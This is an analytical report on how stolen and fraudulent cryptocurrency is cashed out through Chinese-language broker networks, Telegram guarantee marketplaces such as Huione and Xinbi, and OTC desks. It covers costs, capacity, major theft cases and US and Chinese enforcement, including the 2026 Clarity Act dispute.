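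TRM estimates that just over $60 billion went from illicit wallets to services of every kind in 2025, so even if the $103 billion figure is accurate, it can't all have come directly from crimes TRM has traced. The rest would have to be coins that passed through several services, money from people avoiding currency controls, or the proceeds of crimes that began in fiat money, which are difficult to identify on a blockchain.

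American officials gave a much smaller figure for Huione. In May 2025 they believed that the group had laundered around $4 billion in illicit proceeds, according to *FinCEN Designates Cambodia-Based Huione Group a 'Primary Money Laundering Concern'* (2025), an article on MoneyLaundering.com. They were presumably counting money they could link to particular crimes, whereas TRM counted everything the company received. TRM's total is the better guide to how much business passed through the platforms and Huione Pay.

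TRM's growth figures have the same weakness as Chainalysis's. The $103 billion is more than 800 times its 2020 total of only $123 million, but a little more than four times its total for 2022, when the market was already large.

### Fast swaps and slow cash

Black U services cleared transfers of more than $10,000 in an average of 1.6 minutes. At several of them, the customer enters an amount and a destination address, and software carries out the swap. AudiA6 took about an hour to return its customers' coins.

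Running-point brokers and money mules, who depend on recruits working by hand, were slower and less regular. All the services prioritized large transfers. Over time, services that used software became faster with transfers of every size, while those that relied on people remained inefficient with small ones.

Motorcades are limited by staff and travel. In one advertisement, a motorcade operator warned that same-day jobs depended on whether he had people available, and he charged an extra 30,000 yuan (about $4,220) for long-distance trips. Software that swaps coins has no travel expenses and can handle another customer without more staff.

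Motorcades are slower than Black U swaps partly because they handle fiat money. In a Black U swap, the customer sends in tainted coins and 1.6 minutes later has other coins, which he would still need to convert to get dollars or yuan. Motorcades include dealers who meet customers in person, people who withdraw cash from machines, and account holders who pass on bank transfers.

The timings probably make the gap look smaller than it is. Chainalysis can see when coins enter and leave a wallet, but it can't see a courier driving across a city or a mule waiting for a bank to approve a transfer. For a customer who wants cash, these unseen steps may take most of the time. He could use a fast swap to get coins that a broker is more willing to buy, but he would still have to wait for the broker's couriers or mules.

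Speed may also help explain why Black U services can manage without guarantee platforms. A customer who expects his coins back within two minutes soon finds out whether the operator has cheated him, so he has less reason to want a third party to hold the money than someone who waits all afternoon for a courier.

### The end of Huione

Huione Guarantee opened in 2021 and handled at least $31 billion in transactions, by RUSI's count. Silk Road, the best-known early dark web market, handled $216 million. Huione Guarantee belonged to Huione Group, a Phnom Penh-based conglomerate that also included Huione Pay and Huione Crypto, according to Money Laundering News' *FinCEN Bars Huione Group from Financial System* (2025).

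In May 2025 FinCEN declared Huione Group a primary money laundering concern and accused it of laundering the proceeds of North Korean cyber heists and of investment scams run from Southeast Asia. Shortly afterwards Telegram banned thousands of the marketplace's channels, and Huione announced that it was closing the platform. Robinson considers this closer to a rebranding, since Huione encouraged its merchants to move to Tudou Guarantee, in which it had earlier bought a 30% stake.

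Huione Pay kept operating after the marketplace closed, and had its busiest month in July 2025, after both FinCEN's finding and the Telegram bans. In October FinCEN issued its final rule, *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group* (2025), which took effect on 17 November. The rule forbids American financial institutions to keep correspondent accounts for Huione. Foreign institutions use these accounts to make dollar payments. American institutions must also take steps to stop other foreign banks from passing Huione's payments through their correspondent accounts.

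The rule applies to banks and cannot stop one person from sending USDT to another. But a payment company that promises customers fiat money needs banks, and its customers have a reason to withdraw at once if they doubt it can pay. Huione Pay suspended operations and halted withdrawals by 2 December, after an apparent bank run. It received about $803 million in November and $100 million in December, far below its July peak.

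The timing suggests that FinCEN's rule contributed, but Huione had other problems. In October 2025 the United States and Britain sanctioned Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate they accuse of running scam compounds with forced labour, and American prosecutors indicted its chairman, Chen Zhi. One escrow service linked to Prince Group had sent almost 80% of its outgoing money to Huione Pay's wallets, according to TRM. Losing such customers could have damaged Huione even without the rule. TRM says it isn't clear whether the official measures directly caused the run.

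Tudou gained from Huione's closure for a while, and its receipts reached about $70 million a week between May and November 2025. It closed in early 2026 under pressure from Chinese law enforcement, after Chen's arrest. Huione's chairman, Li Xiong, had been extradited and was in Chinese custody by April. In June, the US Treasury's FinCEN proposed extending the rule to another Cambodian company and to any "successor entity" in *Definition of Huione Group, a Financial Institution Operating Outside the United States* (2026). FinCEN said when it announced the proposal that the change is meant to prevent the group from evading the rule.

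### Xinbi's growth and disappearance

Telegram banned Xinbi's channels in May 2025 too, but Xinbi opened new ones, and its daily receipts nearly doubled between 12 May and 22 December. Over roughly the same period, activity fell by almost 100% at Haowang and about 74% at Tudou, according to TRM Labs. At least some of the business that left Huione's platforms presumably went to Xinbi.

Telegram did not close the new channels. When asked why, the company said it no longer prohibited guarantee markets because they gave Chinese users a way around capital controls. This argument has some basis, since people with lawful savings do use underground bankers for this purpose, but it doesn't account for the merchants who sell stolen data and fake identity documents. Robinson says Xinbi was almost entirely devoted to online scams, although nobody has published a breakdown of its customers.

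The operators of Xinbi, an escrow service, began promoting a different messaging app in June 2025 to prepare for another ban. Few customers had moved by late January 2026, when Xinbi had about 346,000 subscribers on Telegram and fewer than 19,000 on the new app. Xinbi can't easily leave Telegram because it depends on buyers and sellers finding each other, and most of them are already there.

Britain sanctioned Xinbi on 26 March 2026, and the United States followed on 9 September. American authorities also seized $52.8 million from 52 wallets and obtained a court warrant for the Telegram channels, according to *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026). The main channel was gone the same day. Elliptic, a tracing firm that had helped find the wallets, said the platform appeared to be offline (*OFAC Sanctions Chinese Scam Platform Xinbi Guarantee*,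 Infosecurity Magazine). The US Treasury also sanctioned the companies behind the new messaging app and Xinbi's payment wallet, which would make it harder for Xinbi to reopen there.

Xinbi was handling about $35 million a day earlier in 2026, so the authorities seized the equivalent of only a day and a half of business. The seizure may do more damage by reducing confidence in the platform. Elliptic argues that merchants and customers now know their wallets could be frozen at any time. A deposit reassures a customer only if the administrators can still pay it out, and Xinbi's deposits were in USDT, which Tether can freeze.

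Estimates of the total amount Xinbi handled range from the Treasury's $24 billion to TRM Labs' $36 billion. TRM apparently counts the same coins twice, once when they arrive and again when they leave. In March 2026 it reported a total volume of $24.2 billion, exactly twice the $12.1 billion it reported in receipts. TRM's *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume* has nearly the same ratio, with receipts of $8.9 billion.

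Vendors have survived earlier closures well. Chainalysis found that Huione vendors continued to trade or advertise on other platforms without interruption, and Tajin Group joined Xinbi about two months after the British sanctions. Chainalysis therefore recommends targeting vendors as well as the platforms where they advertise. Robinson would put more pressure on Telegram and Tether, since dozens of similar marketplaces depend on both companies. A vendor who changes platforms still has to pay a new deposit, and may not recover the old one if the previous platform collapsed or had its coins seized.

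## What cashing out costs and how much the brokers can absorb

Brokers, cash desks and online vendors all quote prices for coins, but a seller can't work out from the quote alone how much he will keep. He also pays to move the coins, and he may lose them, or the cash, before he can spend anything. Suppose he holds coins worth *H*, pays fees or accepts discounts *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, and has a chance *s* of getting through without a seizure or theft. His expected proceeds are

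*H* × (1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × … × *s*.

The table follows a hypothetical thief with $1 million in tainted coins. The fees and the discount are in line with real prices, but the 20% chance of loss is a guess. That 20% covers only what the thief might lose before the buyer takes the coins or while the cash is in transit.

| Term | Rate | Left afterwards | Extra proceeds if the rate were zero |
|---|---|---|---|
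| Network and swap fees | 0.33% | $996,700 | $2,177 |
| Discount for tainted coins | 15% | $847,195 | $116,016 |
| Broker's commission | 3% | $821,779 | $20,333 |
| Chance of seizure or theft | 20% | $657,423 | $164,356 |

The final $657,423 is an average over many such thieves. Any one of them gets either $821,779 or nothing.

An extra percentage point of network fees, broker commission or risk of loss costs the thief about the same, so the ones that can become large matter most. Network fees on a sum this size are trivial, and few brokers charge more than 20%, but the chance of loss can range from almost nothing to almost certain. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* identifies three main stages at which investigators can freeze stolen coins: when the thief exchanges them for bitcoin, when he exchanges them for a stablecoin, and when he cashes out at an exchange. A 10% risk at each stage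 adds up to a 27% chance of losing everything.

This is why a thief might accept a steep discount. An exchange would pay him full price unless it froze his coins. A broker who takes the same 15% and 3%, and fails to deliver one time in 20, leaves him with 78% of the coins' value on average. He would expect to do better with the broker if he thinks the exchange is more than about 22% likely to freeze the coins.

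### What people have charged

Vendors who openly sell the proceeds of hacks and scams sometimes offer them to customers at 10% to 20% below standard rates, according to the Chainalysis chapter in Asia Times. A vendor who bought the coins from a hacker presumably paid less than his customers do, so the hacker may have given up more than 20%.

Cartels pay much less to offload cash. Fortune (2024) reports the range of commissions in the Operation Fortune Runner indictment, and a US Immigration and Customs Enforcement bulletin repeats an example from the Treasury's 2022 risk assessment. The Center for Immigration Studies, an advocacy group, describes a 2019 plea agreement in which a launderer admitted handling about $48 million in drug cash with two others. At the 0.5% commission the government alleged, they would have earned about $240,000. The group also cites a Reuters report that Chinese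 buyers paid such brokers up to 10% for the dollars.

The U.S. Treasury does not give the percentage that cartels pay in its 2026 assessment, but it describes two much more expensive services for other criminals. Five people in the United States collected payments from victims of Nigerian blackmailers, kept about a fifth, and converted the rest to bitcoin for a middleman, who took another share. A Maryland man received money from victims of romance and investment fraud in accounts he controlled and sent it to the fraudsters abroad.

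In *How Do Crypto Flows Finance Slavery?*, Griffin and Mei measured what scammers pay to move coins. They studied "pig butchering", in which a fraudster befriends or courts a victim online and persuades them to invest in a fake scheme. Griffin and Mei followed the money from addresses that victims had reported, across the Ethereum blockchain, to accounts at exchanges. They assumed that accounts receiving more than $100,000 probably belonged to scammers.

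About $4 billion reached those accounts. Moving it there cost the scammers $13.1 million, or 0.33%: $7.8 million in network fees on transfers, $2.1 million in fees on swaps, and $3.2 million lost on swap prices. An earlier draft of Griffin and Mei's study, from February 2024, put transaction fees much higher, at 0.87%.

Large transfers are cheap for their size because the network fee hardly depends on the amount. The fee averaged 9.48% of the amount on transfers below $10,000, but 0.0005% on those above $1 million.

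The table collects these prices with a few from earlier cases and the older estimates that Griffin and Mei cite.

| Service or goods | Price | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly tainted coins | Sometimes 10–20% below standard rates | 2026 | Asia Times |
| Coins advertised as clean | Often above market, no figure | 2026 | Asia Times |
| Laundering cartel cash | 0.5–2% | 2024 | Fortune |
| Laundering cartel cash | 2% | 2022 | ICE |
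| Laundering cartel cash | 0.5% | 2016–2017 | Center for Immigration Studies |
| Laundering cash for criminals through Chinese networks | Less than other launderers, no figure | 2026 | U.S. Treasury |
| Collecting blackmail payments and buying bitcoin | About 20% | 2025 | U.S. Treasury |
| Receiving fraud victims' money and sending it abroad | Usually 20% or more | 2025 | U.S. Treasury |
| Exchanging British drug cash for coins | Often as little as 3% | 2024 | National Crime Agency |
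| Swapping stolen coins through AudiA6 | 3–10% | 2022–2025 | Eurojust |
| Moving scam proceeds to exchange accounts | 0.33% | 2020–2024 | Griffin and Mei |
| Moving euro banknotes from Europe to Colombia | 7–16% | 2016 | Soudijn and Reuter, cited by Griffin and Mei |
| Money laundering commissions in general | 4–12% | 2002 | US Treasury, cited by Griffin and Mei |
| Money laundering commissions in general | 10–20% | 2007 | US Treasury, cited by Griffin and Mei |

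### Why the cheapest quote may cost more

These prices cover different risks. If a broker charges a cartel 2% to change dollars into pesos and pays out at once, the cartel keeps 98% and the broker bears any later loss. If another broker charges 0.5% but the cartel bears the loss of one load in 20, the cartel keeps about 94.5% on average, which is less than it keeps with the broker who charges 2%.

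In the formula, *s* = 1 for the cartel in the first deal, because the 2% fee already includes the price of the risk. Chinese networks can offer terms like these because they earn most of their money from dollar buyers, so a hacker selling coins may not get the same rate.

The discount on tainted coins also compensates the buyer for risk. A buyer who pays $85 for coins with a face value of $100 breaks even if 15% of such coins are frozen. He also wants a profit and compensation for the risk of prosecution, so he presumably expects to lose less than 15%. A discount of 10% to 20% therefore suggests that buyers expect most tainted coins not to be frozen. This inference is rough, because the prices come from advertisements and some buyers may misjudge the risk.

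The 20% fees for handling victims' payments probably reflect both legal risk and labour. The Maryland man received money in his personal and business accounts, where investigators could easily find his name, and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. Many victims' payments are also small, and someone has to collect each one. According to the Treasury, brokers base their fees on how hard the money is to collect, launder and deliver, and how hard the cash will be to dispose of.

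Griffin and Mei's 0.33% leaves out nearly all of this. As they point out, it excludes payments to professional launderers, losses from seizures and the cost of converting coins to fiat money at an exchange. They compare it with the 7% to 16% cost of moving euro notes to Colombia and conclude that cryptocurrency seems a cheaper way to move criminal money across borders. That is probably right for the crossing alone, but a scammer with coins in an exchange account still has to get them out as fiat money, whereas someone who has carried banknotes to Colombia already has cash. The scammer's total cost would be almost 18% if he had to accept the 15% discount and 3% commission of the earlier example, but it could be under 1% if the exchange didn't recognise his coins as criminal.

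### Thirty-four days of business

Chainalysis estimates that Chinese-language laundering networks received almost $44 million a day in 2025. At that rate, the identified networks would need about 34 days to take in $1.5 billion if they served nobody else.

The 34-day estimate is based on how much business the networks did, which may be well below what they could do. Brokers might be able to double their intake for a month if a large client offered a good enough price, but they wouldn't drop all their existing clients for a hacker. If they could take only 10% more than usual, $1.5 billion would take about 11 months. With TRM's broader count of over $100 billion, the estimate falls from 34 days to about five.

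Brokers are limited by how much fiat money their other customers, such as people moving savings out of China, bring them. The $1.5 billion equals the annual foreign currency allowance of 30,000 Chinese citizens, a small share of the country's 1.4 billion people. But brokers have to find customers who want dollars or USDT at the right time and in the right amounts, and who will accept the risk.

Exchanges can absorb even more if they don't stop the deposits. Griffin and Mei estimate that $27.8 billion a year flowed into suspicious exchange accounts between 2021 and 2023, or about $76 million a day. Under stricter or looser tracing rules, the figure ranges from $46 million to $93 million a day. The estimate may count money twice when scammers move it between exchanges, and it may include the proceeds of other crimes. It also covers only deposits, and nobody outside the exchanges can see how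 much account holders withdrew as fiat.

Chainalysis says that pig butchering gangs use centralised exchanges less than they did, possibly because exchanges can freeze their funds. It also says that Chinese-language networks now launder more than 10% of the money stolen in these scams.

Thieves can also have trouble moving stolen cryptocurrency before it reaches a broker. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of states that monitors sanctions on North Korea, describes a theft from the online game Munchables in March 2024. The thieves, probably North Korean IT workers, took ether worth $62.5 million on a small blockchain called Blast. The independent bridges out of Blast carried at most 3 ether at a time, then worth about $11,000, so the thieves would have needed about 5,800 transfers. Blast's own bridge had no such limit but required a 14-day wait. The thieves cashed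 out $6,220 and returned the rest the next day, after talking to Blast's creator.

### How much of the Bybit money reached fiat

The hackers who robbed Bybit on 21 February 2025 were much better prepared. Lawfare's *The World's Underground Bankers*, written by TRM Labs staff, reports that they had moved at least $160 million within two days and more than $400 million by 26 February. Less than a week later they had transferred nearly all the stolen ether to new addresses and exchanged most of it for bitcoin. Elliptic told The Record that they had to pause at one point because a swap service couldn't handle the volume, but resumed the next day.

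This was only layering, and the next steps were slower. Cryptonewz (2025) reported in March that the mixers the hackers were using typically processed no more than $10 million a day. If that was their combined limit, mixing the whole sum would have taken about five months. On 21 April, Bybit's chief executive said that investigators could no longer trace 27.95% of the money, or roughly $400 million. Most of it had gone through mixers and then bridges to P2P and OTC platforms, according to Cryptonewz's *Over $380M Worth of Crypto Stolen During Bybit's $1.4B Hack* (2025). Some of these coins may have been sold for fiat money, but coins can become untraceable without being sold.

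By about May 2025, the hackers had sent hundreds of millions of dollars to probable Chinese brokers. Investigators blocked some of the transfers, but Lawfare reports that most went through. It infers from the brokers' usual business that they "likely" converted the coins to fiat money. By then, a bounty programme had led to freezes of nearly $53 million, less than 4% of the amount stolen.

According to DL News's report on the sanctions team's findings, a partner in Hong Kong helped convert more than $100 million linked to Bybit, and Russian brokers cashed out at least $60 million in stolen assets. BeInCrypto's report on the findings links the Russian $60 million to Bybit too. If that is correct, the two amounts total about $160 million, or 11% of the theft. Neither outlet says when the money was paid out.

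Elliptic's estimate is much higher. The hackers laundered over $1 billion in the first six months, mainly through suspected Chinese OTC desks, and had processed the overwhelming majority of the coins within a year, according to Crowdfund Insider's *North Korea’s Crypto Theft Machine Shows No Signs of Slowing* (2026). The six-month figure works out at about $5.5 million a day, an eighth of what Chinese-language networks received from all their clients. So the networks could have handled the Bybit coins over six months while still serving most of their usual customers. The networks may have been unable to work faster, or the hackers may have chosen to go slowly, perhaps to avoid pushing down the price.

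Nobody has published the price the North Koreans paid. CryptoSlate's *North Korea’s hackers could have laundered as much as $1.5 billion* reports that Tay Monahan, a security researcher, said they would have kept more than $1.5 billion from a series of hacks worth about $1.8 billion, even if they had lost 15% to freezes, fees and brokers. The 15% was her optimistic guess about their losses. It is close to the advertised discounts on tainted coins, but neither figure comes from a record of what the brokers paid, so they don't confirm each other.

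### Two bitcoin fortunes that stayed mostly unsold

Ilya Lichtenstein hacked the exchange Bitfinex in August 2016 and stole 119,754 bitcoin, then worth about $71 million. Over the next five years, he and his wife, Heather Morgan, moved about 25,000 of them out of his wallet. They used accounts in false names, dark web markets and other cryptocurrencies, and bought gold coins, which Morgan buried. In early 2022, American investigators decrypted a file in his online storage and found the wallet's private keys. They seized more than 94,000 bitcoin, by then worth about $3.6 billion.

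Lichtenstein had sold or moved only about a fifth of the coins. He may have had trouble finding buyers, or he may have kept the rest because they were gaining value. Bitcoin's price rose so much that the unsold coins were worth 50 times the original theft. At 2016 prices, the whole theft was less than two days' business for the Chinese-language networks of 2025, but those networks were much smaller when he needed them. Holding the coins for years also gave investigators more time to find the keys.

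Zhimin Qian ran an investment fraud in China that took money from more than 128,000 people, and fled to Britain in 2017 with a fortune in bitcoin. Her assistant, Jian Wen, who had worked in a Chinese takeaway, tried to buy expensive houses in London, including one in Hampstead for £23.5 million. Property buyers in Britain have to explain where their money comes from, and Wen could not do so convincingly. Her attempts drew police attention, and the police eventually seized more than 61,000 bitcoin. When Qian pleaded guilty in September 2025, the bitcoin was worth about £5 billion.

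At $44 million a day, the Chinese-language networks would need about five months to absorb that much. But Qian's immediate problem was that she couldn't explain the money to a solicitor. The two women had no trouble converting smaller amounts. They rented a house in Hampstead for more than £17,000 a month, and Wen bought jewellery and two flats in Dubai. Even if a broker had given Qian £23.5 million in cash for her coins, she couldn't have bought the house she wanted without explaining the money. For someone who wants to spend openly, the chance of loss in the formula applies to the purchase as well as the sale of the coins.

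### The cases nobody hears about

Lichtenstein and Qian are famous because the police caught them with most of the money. Someone who sold a similar fortune to brokers and spent it quietly would probably never appear in a court record. The known cases can't show how often this happens, because they mostly come from successful investigations.

The bias could be large. Suppose 80 out of 100 thieves cash out and 20 fail, and court records describe 18 of the failures but only 8 of the successes. A researcher who relied on those 26 cases would calculate a success rate of 31%, when the true rate was 80%.

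Even when investigators can follow stolen coins to a broker's address, his payment to the thief may exist only as a bank transfer between two companies or an entry in a private ledger. Estimates of laundered money can therefore also be too high, since a broker who receives coins may cheat the thief or lose the cash before delivering it.

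## Laws and enforcement against the brokers

A broker who buys a hacker's coins in the United States may be committing two crimes. The first is money laundering, for which prosecutors generally have to prove that he knew the money came from crime. The second is running a money transfer business without registering it or getting a licence, which is illegal even if none of the coins came from crime. Prosecutors can therefore use the second charge against a broker who deliberately never asked where his customers' coins came from.

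### Duties on paper and on the phone

Under American rules, a money transmitter accepts money, or something else of value, from one person and passes it on to another person or place. Developers who only write and distribute software don't count, because they do neither. A P2P trader can count even if he works alone from a phone. Under FinCEN's 2019 guidance, it matters whether he trades as a business or only sells his own coins now and then.

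A money transmitter must register with FinCEN, and most states also require a licence. It must also run an anti-money laundering programme, identify customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. Section 1960 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to operate without the registration or the licence. A separate part of the section covers anyone who knowingly transmits criminal money.

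Other countries have similar laws because FATF asks for them. In Recommendation 15, FATF tells governments to license or register virtual asset service providers and make them follow anti-laundering rules. The Blockchain Association (2026), an American trade group, notes that FATF's term covers people who exchange, transfer or hold cryptocurrency for others as a business. It does not cover someone who only writes wallet software or helps run a blockchain. Recommendation 16 is the basis of the Travel Rule, which covers sender and recipient details.

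The table compares what these duties mean for an unregistered broker and for the companies he relies on.

| Duty | A broker who trades from a phone | The bank or exchange he uses |
|---|---|---|
| Registration or licence | Needs one, but may never apply | Normally has one |
| Customer identification | Should identify his clients | Identifies the broker, not his clients |
| Suspicious-activity reports | Should report his own clients | Reports the broker if his account looks odd |
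| Travel Rule | Should collect names and pass them on | Exchanges names with other regulated firms |

Most of these rules have little practical effect on the broker. Supervisors don't know he exists, so nobody inspects his records, and the missing paperwork causes him trouble only after police have found him. Banks and exchanges, by contrast, have licences and a great deal of money to lose. In 2023 the exchange Binance and its founder pleaded guilty in a settlement worth more than $4 billion, partly because the company had never registered as a money transmitter. *Crypto's Dirty Money Problem* (Greytak and Burkhart, 2026), a report for the anti-corruption group Transparency International U.S., calls the case a basic compliance failure on a global scale.

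Stablecoin regulation has a similar gap between issuers and the brokers who trade their tokens. The GENIUS Act, which Congress passed in July 2025 and which takes effect on 18 January 2027, treats stablecoin issuers as financial institutions that must identify their direct customers and report suspicious activity. But after the first sale, a token can pass through many unhosted wallets and OTC brokers who are not the issuer's customers, and FATF's 2026 stablecoin report highlights misuse in these P2P trades. Greytak and Burkhart would require issuers to monitor this later trading too, since issuers can see the transfers and can often block them, although they would still see addresses rather than names.

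### Banks in America, a ban in China

American authorities pressure brokers largely through exchanges and banks. When the Treasury sanctions a broker, Americans may not deal with him and exchanges block his known addresses, although he can create new ones in seconds. FinCEN also tells banks what to look for. In its August 2025 advisory on Chinese networks, it asked them to include a key term in any related report. Financial institutions then filed more than 500 reports with that term, covering about $7.1 billion in suspicious transactions, according to FinCEN's *Treasury Convenes Financial Institutions and Law Enforcement*.

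That is about $14 million per report, six times the average in FinCEN's earlier study. Banks may have used the term only for large networks. The transactions go back to December 2018, so banks may also have searched years of old records once they knew the signs. The figure shows that banks responded to the advisory, but not whether the brokers moved less money afterwards.

China has banned cryptocurrency brokering instead of licensing it. In September 2021 its central bank and nine other government bodies declared that exchanging or brokering cryptocurrency as a business is an illegal financial activity, even when a foreign exchange serves mainland residents online. In August 2024 the country's highest court and top prosecutors listed transactions in "virtual assets" among the recognised ways of laundering money. The central bank warned in November 2025 that stablecoins could not meet customer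 identification rules.

Because of the ban, mainland Chinese police have no licensed exchanges from which to request customer files. They have to investigate the fiat side of trades, through banks and payment apps, which helps explain why P2P traders there so often complain of frozen accounts. The ban also means that families with lawful savings have to look for the same unlicensed brokers as fraudsters do. American desks, unlike mainland ones, can become legal by registering.

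The ban did not end the trade, which more than quadrupled between 2022 and 2025 by TRM's count. The trade might have grown faster without the ban, and many of the services operate from Southeast Asia, where Chinese police cannot directly reach them. But the ban did nothing to reduce the demand that China's currency controls create.

### The dispute over the Clarity Act

In 2026, American police groups, banks and cryptocurrency companies fought over the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, a bill that would change who has these duties. The bill would mainly divide supervision of cryptocurrency markets between two federal agencies, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The argument about laundering centred on Section 604, numbered 10604 in later drafts.

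This section protects "non-controlling" developers and service providers. A developer qualifies only if it has neither the legal right nor the ability to move users' coins on its own, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Clarity Act faces growing pushback from US administration* (2026). Prosecutors could not treat such a developer as an unlicensed money transmitter merely for writing software or running infrastructure.

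The section would not protect an OTC broker, because he takes possession of the client's coins and decides when to pay. It matters to him indirectly, because his clients' coins may pass through mixers, bridges and decentralised exchanges before he receives them. If nobody behind those services has to screen users or keep records, investigators have fewer leads when the coins reach him.

The National Sheriffs' Association's *Regulating the Digital-Asset Marketplace and CLARITY* (2026) contains the longest list of objections. The sheriffs complain that the bill would put new anti-laundering duties only on brokers, dealers and exchanges in digital commodities, while exempting decentralised trading protocols and mixers. They would prefer the bill to cover businesses that earn at least $1 million a year from a decentralised platform, have employees, try to attract users, and either helped build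 or run the platform or can propose changes to it.

The association also joined three other police and prosecutors' groups in a letter to the acting attorney general in June. They said they were concerned about exemptions for people whose activities help move the money, and did not object to people who merely write code. *Law enforcement, banks warn of money laundering gaps* (Medina, 2026) reports that the signatories claim to represent more than 70,000 law enforcement professionals.

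Banks criticized the bill on different grounds. The Bank Policy Institute's *Existing Law Already Covers Crypto AML* (2026) disputes supporters' claim that Congress must act because cryptocurrency lacks anti-laundering rules. It argues that the Treasury can already impose such rules on much of the market, so the bill's carve-outs would weaken the existing framework. Banks also have a competitive interest in the bill. In a joint statement, the Consumer Bankers Association, the Bank Policy Institute and four other groups objected that it would endanger local lending, and asked for tighter limits on interest-like payments to stablecoin holders.

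The Blockchain Association, an industry group, replies that the police have misread the text. It says Section 10301 requires the SEC to write rules for people who control platforms that are decentralised in name only, such as people who can change how a platform works or shut users out. Anyone who launders money, evades sanctions or conspires with criminals could still be prosecuted, according to the association. It also argues that regulating everyone who earns revenue from the market, as the sheriffs want, would cover cloud companies and internet providers, which cannot identify a thief.

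Section 10301 of the bill would regulate platforms that someone controls and leave out those that nobody controls. The dispute is over businesses that earn fees from platforms they cannot control. Senate Banking Committee minority staff object that such a business could make millions and have no anti-laundering duties. The industry answers that a company cannot block a transfer it has no power over. Both sides are partly right, because a company that cannot block transfers could often still screen people who reach the platform through its own website. The bill offers only Treasury guidance on such screening.

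Section 604 of the Clarity Act would limit prosecutions of non-controlling developers for unlicensed money transmission, although the Blockchain Association and Crypto Council for Innovation's *Joint Statement in Response to Law Enforcement Engagement on the Clarity Act* (2026) denies this. Prosecutors could no longer rely on a missing registration. They would have to prove that the developer specifically intended to transfer money he knew came from crime or was meant for it, which is much harder when the developer runs a mixer and avoids learning about its users.

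Police were also divided. The Fraternal Order of Police, the Major Cities Chiefs Association and at least two other groups backed the bill, and an association of large sheriffs' offices dropped its opposition in July. The bill offered police money, but its supporters give different amounts. The Blockchain Association counts $3 billion over five years for state and local agencies, while *Combatting Illicit Finance*, from the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, lists $150 million in grants. They may be describing different drafts.

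*New Clarity Act text lands before key Senate vote* (Crypto in America, 2026) reports that Republicans changed the Clarity Act's provisions on decentralised finance again days before the vote, so some of the summer's objections may no longer apply. On 15 September the Senate voted 49 to 50 on whether to take up the bill, which needed 60 votes. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* identifies the president's own cryptocurrency income as the central dispute, so laundering was not the main obstacle.

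The CLARITY Act lapses on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate revives it first, and its chief Senate sponsor puts the chance of that at zero, according to the Turkish report *ABD'nin kripto yasası için gözler o tarihe çevrildi*. Democrats will then control both chambers. Two House Democrats think a new version could pass in 2027, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats See Path to Reviving CLARITY Act in 2027* (2026). Until then, the existing rules still apply, and unregistered brokers violate them whether or not the bill passes.

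### Fewer launderers or different ones

A client whose broker goes to prison may hire another, so police can't tell from arrests and seized cash whether enforcement reduces laundering or only moves it to other brokers. To find out, researchers have to follow the clients as well as the imprisoned broker.

The sharpest measured drop is in the use of Tornado Cash, a mixer that runs as a set of programs on several blockchains. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, counted its deposits and withdrawals on three blockchains. Before the sanctions, users made more than 3,800 deposits a week on Ethereum. Within a month of the sanctions, activity had fallen by over 90% on all three blockchains, and the pools for the largest sums shrank most. Weekly activity on Ethereum was still in the low hundreds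 in mid-2025, although the Treasury had lifted the sanctions that March.

Sanctions were probably the main cause, but Dutch police arrested one of the developers in the same week, which must have frightened users too. Cristodaro and colleagues did not track copies of Tornado Cash or rival mixers, so some of the lost business may have moved to them.

The result is a poor guide to how sanctions affect brokers. A mixer hides each user among the others, so it becomes less useful as users leave, but a broker's client gets the same cash however many other customers the broker has.

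In *Assessing the Impact of Sanctions in the Crypto Ecosystem*, Zola, Medina and Orduna (2024) studied the 43 sanctioned people and companies whose Bitcoin addresses the US Treasury had published. They compared the movement of funds at those addresses before the sanctions, in the following week and month, and up to February 2024. About half stopped using the addresses. The rest kept moving money through them, more often to exchanges than to mixers.

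Even the half that stopped may have lost very little. Someone whose address appears on a public list has good reason to open another, and that switch would count as a success for sanctions under this method. The other half is more informative, because these people kept using addresses that any exchange could look up. They presumably found exchanges that didn't check or didn't care.

The best evidence that clients move comes from dark web markets, where researchers could follow users from one site to the next. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) covers Bitcoin payments on 31 markets between 2013 and 2019, of which 24 closed abruptly after police raids or because the operators ran off with the money. Total trade dipped after each closure and then recovered. Users moved quickly, usually to the largest surviving market or the one that shared the most users with the old one.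 Those who moved had spent more than those who didn't.

These markets mostly sold drugs, but something similar happened among the launderers' marketplaces, where Xinbi's business grew after Huione closed. Customers can easily replace a marketplace if they can find another with a search, but a trusted broker may be harder to replace because clients choose him through introductions and past deals. Nobody seems to have measured how long a hacker or a drug gang needs to find a new broker.

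There is less evidence on fees. The main claim, that commissions rose in London, comes from the National Crime Agency, which ran Operation Destabilise itself. Testing it would require comparing commissions in London with those in a city without the arrests over the same months. Nobody seems to have done this, or to have compared how quickly brokers paid out before and after an arrest.

Higher fees might not reduce laundering much anyway. The hypothetical thief with $1 million in tainted coins expected to keep about $657,000. If arrests doubled his broker's commission from 3% to 6%, he would expect to keep about $637,000. He would almost certainly still sell, because the coins cost him little to steal and he can't spend most of them as they are. The extra $20,000 would go to brokers who had not been caught, and might attract new ones.

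## Holding and spending cryptocurrency without converting it

Someone who can't find a broker he trusts can keep his coins and try to pay for things with them. How well this works depends on which coins he holds and what he wants to buy. USDT is a risky choice, even for a government, because Tether can freeze it. In April 2026 Tether froze more than $344 million in USDT at two addresses, and the next day the US Treasury listed the addresses as belonging to the Central Bank of Iran, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack*.

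### How an issuer freezes an address

USDT exists as a program on several blockchains. The program records how many tokens each address owns, and a holder moves his tokens by signing with his private key. Tether, the issuer, has its own keys, which let it create and destroy tokens and blacklist addresses. If someone tries to send USDT from a blacklisted address, the program rejects the transfer even though the signature is valid, and the tokens remain at that address, where everyone can still see them.

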